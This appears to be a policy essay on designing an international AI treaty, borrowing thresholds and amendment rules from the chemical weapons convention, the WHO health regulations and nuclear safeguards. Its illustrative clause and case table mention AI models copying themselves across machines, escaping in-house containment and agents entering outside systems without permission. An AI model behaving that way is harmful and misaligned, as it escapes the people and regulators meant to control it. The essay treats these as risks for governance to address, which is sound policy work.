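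Answers to the vaguest questions matched the experts' view least often, only half the time on whether an event was "serious" and 58% of the time on whether it was "unusual". The match was 81% for international spread and 96% for travel and trade restrictions. A single investigator applied the questions strictly, whereas officials who use their own judgment report less. Edelstein and colleagues still thought the test good enough, because missing an epidemic does far more harm than looking into a false alarm.

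That reasoning holds for a report, but not for a ban. Suppose that developers finish 40 frontier models in a year, that four of them are dangerous, and that a general test for AI is as accurate as the health questions were. It would flag

0.956 × 4 ≈ 4 dangerous models

0.62 × 36 ≈ 22 harmless models

Member states could accept 26 notifications a year, but not a reviewer that blocked 22 harmless models to stop four dangerous ones. A general test should therefore lead to notification and further examination, and a reviewer should need a more precise test to refuse a release.

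### A ban by purpose and a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 makes a similar distinction. It bans all toxic chemicals except those intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against chemical weapons, and held in types and amounts that fit that purpose. A city may therefore use chlorine to clean drinking water, but an army may not drop it on a town. Because the ban doesn't depend on a list of chemicals, it covers chlorine without naming it and also covers chemicals invented after the treaty was written.

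Inspectors can't visit every place that holds a toxic chemical, so the convention also lists chemicals in three schedules and sets the quantities that trigger declarations and inspections.

| Schedule | Example | A site must be declared above | Routine inspections above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: few or no uses except as weapons | Sarin | 100 grams made per year for research or medicine | Any declared site |
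| 2: some commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in inks and to make mustard gas | 1 tonne per year | 10 tonnes per year |
| 3: made in bulk by industry | Phosgene, used to make plastics | 30 tonnes per year | 200 tonnes per year |

The amounts for Schedule 2 differ by chemical, and the most toxic ones have lower limits. The schedules don't limit the ban. In March 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok, one of a family of Soviet nerve agents, against the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal. No schedule included the Novichoks at the time, but using one as a weapon was already illegal. Adding them to Schedule 1 brought duties to declare them and accept inspections, which OPCW's *Guidance for States Parties on Article VI Declaration Obligations and Inspections* (2020) explains. (The OPCW is the convention's inspectorate.)

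In August 2020, two months after that change took effect, somebody poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a related nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The treaty's broad ban still covered it. This is the best argument for pairing a list with a broad rule, because anyone can read a list and choose something that isn't on it.

The Biological Weapons Convention relies on a broad rule alone. It bans biological agents and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, but it has no schedules, thresholds or inspectors. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) describes how the Soviet Union ran a secret weapons programme while a member, which defectors revealed, and notes that the United States later rejected a proposal for verification, partly to protect commercial secrets. The treaty's main weakness was that nobody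 had the job of applying the rule to a particular laboratory, not how the rule was worded. An AI treaty that banned "catastrophic" models without paying for testers would have the same defect.

A purpose test also suits AI models less well than chemicals. A factory usually keeps phosgene for one purpose, while millions of people use a general-purpose model for many different purposes. The broad rule in an AI treaty would have to concern the harm a model makes possible, because its developer's intentions are a poor guide to how others will use it.

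### Three ways to change a list

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a fast route for technical changes to its annexes. If the OPCW's Executive Council recommends a change and no member objects within 90 days, the change is approved. If any member objects, the question goes to the conference of all members.

According to Arms Control Association's *CWC States Update List of Banned Chemicals*, Russia at first objected when Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding the Novichoks to the Chemical Weapons Convention's list, but agreed once the others had accepted chemicals that it wanted to add. The conference adopted both proposals on 27 November 2019. They covered five families of chemicals and were the first additions since 1997, according to Chemistry World. They took effect on 7 June 2020 (OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019)).

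The fast route had taken 27 months from the attack. At the 4.7-month doubling time that UK AISI estimated early in 2026, the length of cyber task AI models can complete would grow over the same period by a factor of

2^(27/4.7) ≈ 54

Under the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, a vote can bind even unwilling members, but only to adjust the cuts in substances that are already listed.

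| Procedure | How a change passes | What one unwilling state can do | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons, technical changes | No objection within 90 days, or a decision by the conference | Force the conference to decide | 180 days after approval |
| Health regulations, amendments | WHO's assembly adopts it | Reject it for itself | 12 months after formal notice |
| Montreal Protocol, adjustments | Consensus, or a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both richer and poorer countries | Only leave the treaty | 6 months after formal notice |

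An AI treaty could make its test conditions easier to amend than its list of hazards. Test conditions go out of date within months, and updating them doesn't expand what the reviewer can judge. Adding a hazard should require a higher voting threshold because it gives the reviewer a new subject.

### Harm in another state

In 2001 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, adopted articles on preventing transboundary harm from dangerous activities. The articles never became a treaty, but governments and courts refer to them. They define transboundary harm as harm to people, property or the environment in a place under the jurisdiction or control of a state other than the one where the activity happens, "whether or not the States concerned share a common border".

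The articles apply where there is a risk of "significant" harm. This includes a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. Including unlikely disasters is useful for AI, because a reviewer could then consider a model that would probably hurt nobody but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of contributing to 100,000 deaths.

The definition also requires the harm to come about through the activity's "physical consequences", a phrase the commission chose in order to exclude economic policy, such as a change in interest rates that hurts a neighbouring country. A pathogen has physical consequences, but it is less obvious that a stolen password or a mathematical discovery does. Drafters who borrow the definition should drop the phrase and explicitly exclude ordinary economic competition.

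The articles give countries that may be harmed a right to be consulted, but not to block the activity. The state of origin must authorise the activity, warn those countries, and wait up to six months for their answer. If consultations fail, it may still go ahead as long as it takes their interests into account. This is much weaker than dual-key approval, which also requires the reviewer's consent.

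The UN industrial accidents convention of 1992, which mainly covers Europe, is more concrete. Its annex lists substances and amounts, such as 25 tonnes of chlorine or 150 kilograms of methyl isocyanate, the gas that killed thousands of people in Bhopal in 1984. A plant comes under the convention if it holds at least the listed amount and an accident there could affect another country. For fires, explosions and toxic releases into the air, members agreed that a plant meets the second condition if it is within 15 kilometres of the border. If two countries disagree about a plant, either can ask a commission of experts to decide. The two countries may also agree to treat a plant as hazardous even if the annex doesn't cover it.

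A model on a server in Virginia can be reached as easily from Nairobi as from New York, so distance can't separate international AI cases from national ones. The drafters have to use the type and size of the harm instead.

The accidents convention also explicitly excludes some things, including nuclear accidents and military installations. These exclusions are easy to apply, because everyone can tell whether a site is a military base, and they reassure governments that the treaty won't expand into subjects they never agreed to discuss.

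### Kilograms and capabilities

Nuclear inspectors have the most definite thresholds. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of material with which the possibility of making a bomb "cannot be excluded". That is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. AI developers arrived at nearly the same standard, but without a numerical threshold, when they began adding safeguards to models whose danger they could not rule out.

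Even kilograms are hard to count in a large plant. Suppose that a factory processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is

8,000 × 0.01 = 80 kilograms

which is ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore add cameras, seals and surprise visits to the accounts. But they know what they are looking for, and if somebody takes 8 kilograms, the plant has 8 kilograms less.

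AI capabilities can't be tracked and measured the way plutonium can. A thief can copy a model and leave the original in place. Testers can only infer what a model can do from how it performs under conditions they have chosen. And unlike a kilogram of plutonium, which doesn't grow, a model may gain abilities after its release when somebody trains it further or connects it to better software.

An AI treaty can still have numbers, but they would describe a test and its result, so the test conditions would be part of the legal threshold. A company that chose to test its model with half the computing power would in effect be using a different threshold.

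### An illustrative clause

The following clause combines these models with thresholds suggested by the evidence on weapons, cyberattacks and replication. It is an illustration, and no government has proposed it.

> **Illustrative clause**
>
> 1. *Listed hazards.* A frontier model needs the consent of both its national regulator and the reviewer before release if tests under the Technical Annex show, or cannot rule out, that without its safeguards it:
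>    (a) at least doubles people's success at tasks needed to make a biological or chemical weapon;
>    (b) breaks two of five programs named in the Annex without human help; or
>    (c) copies itself through three machines with current security updates after a single request.
>
> 2. *Refusal.* The reviewer may refuse consent only on positive evidence that the release version would substantially help someone cause a catastrophe outside the developer's state, or could cause one itself. Without such evidence, it may still require safeguards.
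>
> 3. *Unlisted risks.* A state must notify the reviewer within 72 hours of learning of any other risk from a frontier model, released or not, if the risk:
>    (a) could kill 1,000 people or cost a state 1% of its yearly output;
>    (b) could do part of that harm outside the developer's state; and
>    (c) either goes well beyond what people could do with AI models available on a fixed date, or cannot be removed by any state acting alone.
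>    The notice must describe the danger and the remedy but omit any method of attack. The reviewer may investigate and convene members, but may not refuse consent on this ground.
>
> 4. *Incidents.* A state must report within 72 hours any case in which an AI agent enters outside systems without permission.
>
> 5. *Amendment.* Changes to the Technical Annex take effect after 90 days unless a third of members object. Members may add a listed hazard by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the states where frontier developers are based. The addition lapses after 12 months unless they confirm it by the same vote.
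>
> 6. *National subjects.* National regulators alone decide on discrimination, privacy, copyright, employment, consumer protection and political speech. The treaty does not cover systems that armed forces build for themselves.

The figures are negotiable. A floor of 1,000 deaths lies between California's 50 and the "thousands" in OpenAI's framework. Paragraph 1 determines which models the reviewer examines, and paragraph 2 sets a higher standard for stopping one. A model that can attack browsers could therefore still go on sale if its safeguards hold.

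Paragraph 3 is stricter than the health regulations because it requires both severity and cross-border harm, while Annex 2 of the regulations needs only a yes to any two of its questions.

### Four cases

| Case | Paragraph | Who decides on release | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trial finds that a model more than doubles novices' success in biology | 1 | Both keys | Safeguards, or refusal if they fail |
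| A model copies itself from machine to machine | 1, and 4 if it escapes | Both keys | Safeguards, or refusal if they fail |
| Models find weaknesses in widely used cryptography | 3 | National regulator | Notice to all members |
| A hiring tool rejects qualified women | 6 | National regulator | No role for the reviewer |

In the biological case, a large trial might put the uplift between 2.2 and 4.1, entirely above the limit of two. If the company offered the model only through its own servers, with filters that withstood testing, the released version would give much less help and both keyholders could approve the release. If the company wanted to publish the weights, the reviewer would have grounds to refuse, because users could remove the filters. For the models of mid-2025, the range included both two and no effect, so the reviewer could have required safeguards but not refused consent.

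The reviewer's consent would probably matter most for a model that can copy itself, because the copies could end up in countries that gain nothing from it. But the clause requires that consent only for release. If the company used the model only in-house, the national regulator would set the conditions, such as cutting the model off from the open internet, and foreign governments would hear of the model only if it got out. Closing this gap would mean requiring the reviewer's consent for internal use too, which governments of countries with leading developers are likely to resist much harder than consent for release.

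The cryptography findings meet paragraph 3 because an attack based on them could cost a country more than 1% of its output if it disrupted banking, the same algorithms protect every country, and no government can replace them everywhere. They don't meet any description in paragraph 1, because nobody attacked anything. The developer's government would have 72 hours to tell the reviewer which algorithms to replace. The clause leaves the release decision to the national regulator, since refusing to release one model doesn't remove a weakness that others can find. The US government would probably object to the deadline and might ask for more time to protect its own networks first.

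The hiring tool shows why the drafters shouldn't simply copy the two-out-of-four rule. If companies in 30 countries use the tool, the harm crosses borders, and most of those countries can't repair a model that belongs to a foreign company, so the answer to two of the four questions is yes. But the tool falls far below paragraph 3's floor for deaths or losses, and paragraph 6 excludes it anyway. Each country can still ban the tool or fine the firms that use it, though its regulator may be unable to examine the model, a weakness that critics of the EU's Code of Practice also feared. A separate duty on the developer's regulator to answer foreign regulators' questions would help without adding to what the international reviewer must judge.

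### Vagueness, mission creep and sovereignty

Paragraph 3 could be criticized as vague, since almost anything "could" kill 1,000 people if someone imagines enough steps. Annex 2 has the same problem, which WHO eases by publishing non-binding examples to guide officials. Edelstein and colleagues recommended more specific criteria and better training if false alarms became a burden. An expert commission, as in the accidents convention, is another option for disputed cases. Vagueness also does less damage here because paragraph 3 can lead to at most an investigation and a meeting.

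Mission creep worries governments more. A reviewer set up to judge pathogens might start to judge political speech, one reasonable-looking step at a time. The Chemical Weapons Convention guards against this in challenge inspections, which one member can demand at another's site. The Executive Council can stop one within 12 hours, by a three-quarters majority, if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the convention's scope. WHO's temporary recommendations expire after three months unless the director-general renews them, as set out in the amended text in the European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024). The 12-month limit in paragraph 5 works the same way, so a hazard added in a panic lapses after a year unless members still want it.

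Sovereignty is the hardest objection to meet. The health regulations let a country reject an amendment or accept it with reservations. If at least a third of the other countries object to a reservation and the country keeps it, WHO's assembly can vote on whether the reservation is compatible with the regulations' purpose. The United States rejected the 2024 amendments in July 2025, saying they threatened its sovereignty.

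An opt-out does limited damage in a health treaty, because other countries still benefit from one another's reports. It would do far more damage in an AI treaty, where one country's refusal could exclude most of the leading models. Paragraph 5 therefore gives the states with frontier developers a collective power to block instead of an opt-out. If only the United States and China counted as such states, a majority would require both, so each would have a veto, though they might not join on any other terms.

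States can also withdraw from a treaty. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviews withdrawal rules in older treaties and recommends four months' notice for an agreement that caps the computing power used in training. Finke reasons that the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members must be able to leave within that time if an outsider starts catching up. But OpenAI took only 27 days to go from its first warning about Astra to a release. Under a treaty like the one illustrated here, a government could give notice when its company built a dangerous model, and the company could wait four months and release it without the second key. The treaty could prevent this by keeping its duties in force for any model that the reviewer had begun to examine before the government gave notice.

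A more modest design would leave companies entirely to their own governments. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an organisation that certifies countries, while national regulators deal with developers. Members would refuse imports that contain AI from uncertified countries and could stop selling them specialised chips. This protects trade secrets, since no international inspector needs a company's weights. Trager and colleagues also want the organisation's board designed so that nobody can use it for political ends outside its mandate. But the reviewer would have no say of its own over any particular model. The threat of lost trade would also be weakest against the United States, because countries that shut out American AI would give up most of the best models.
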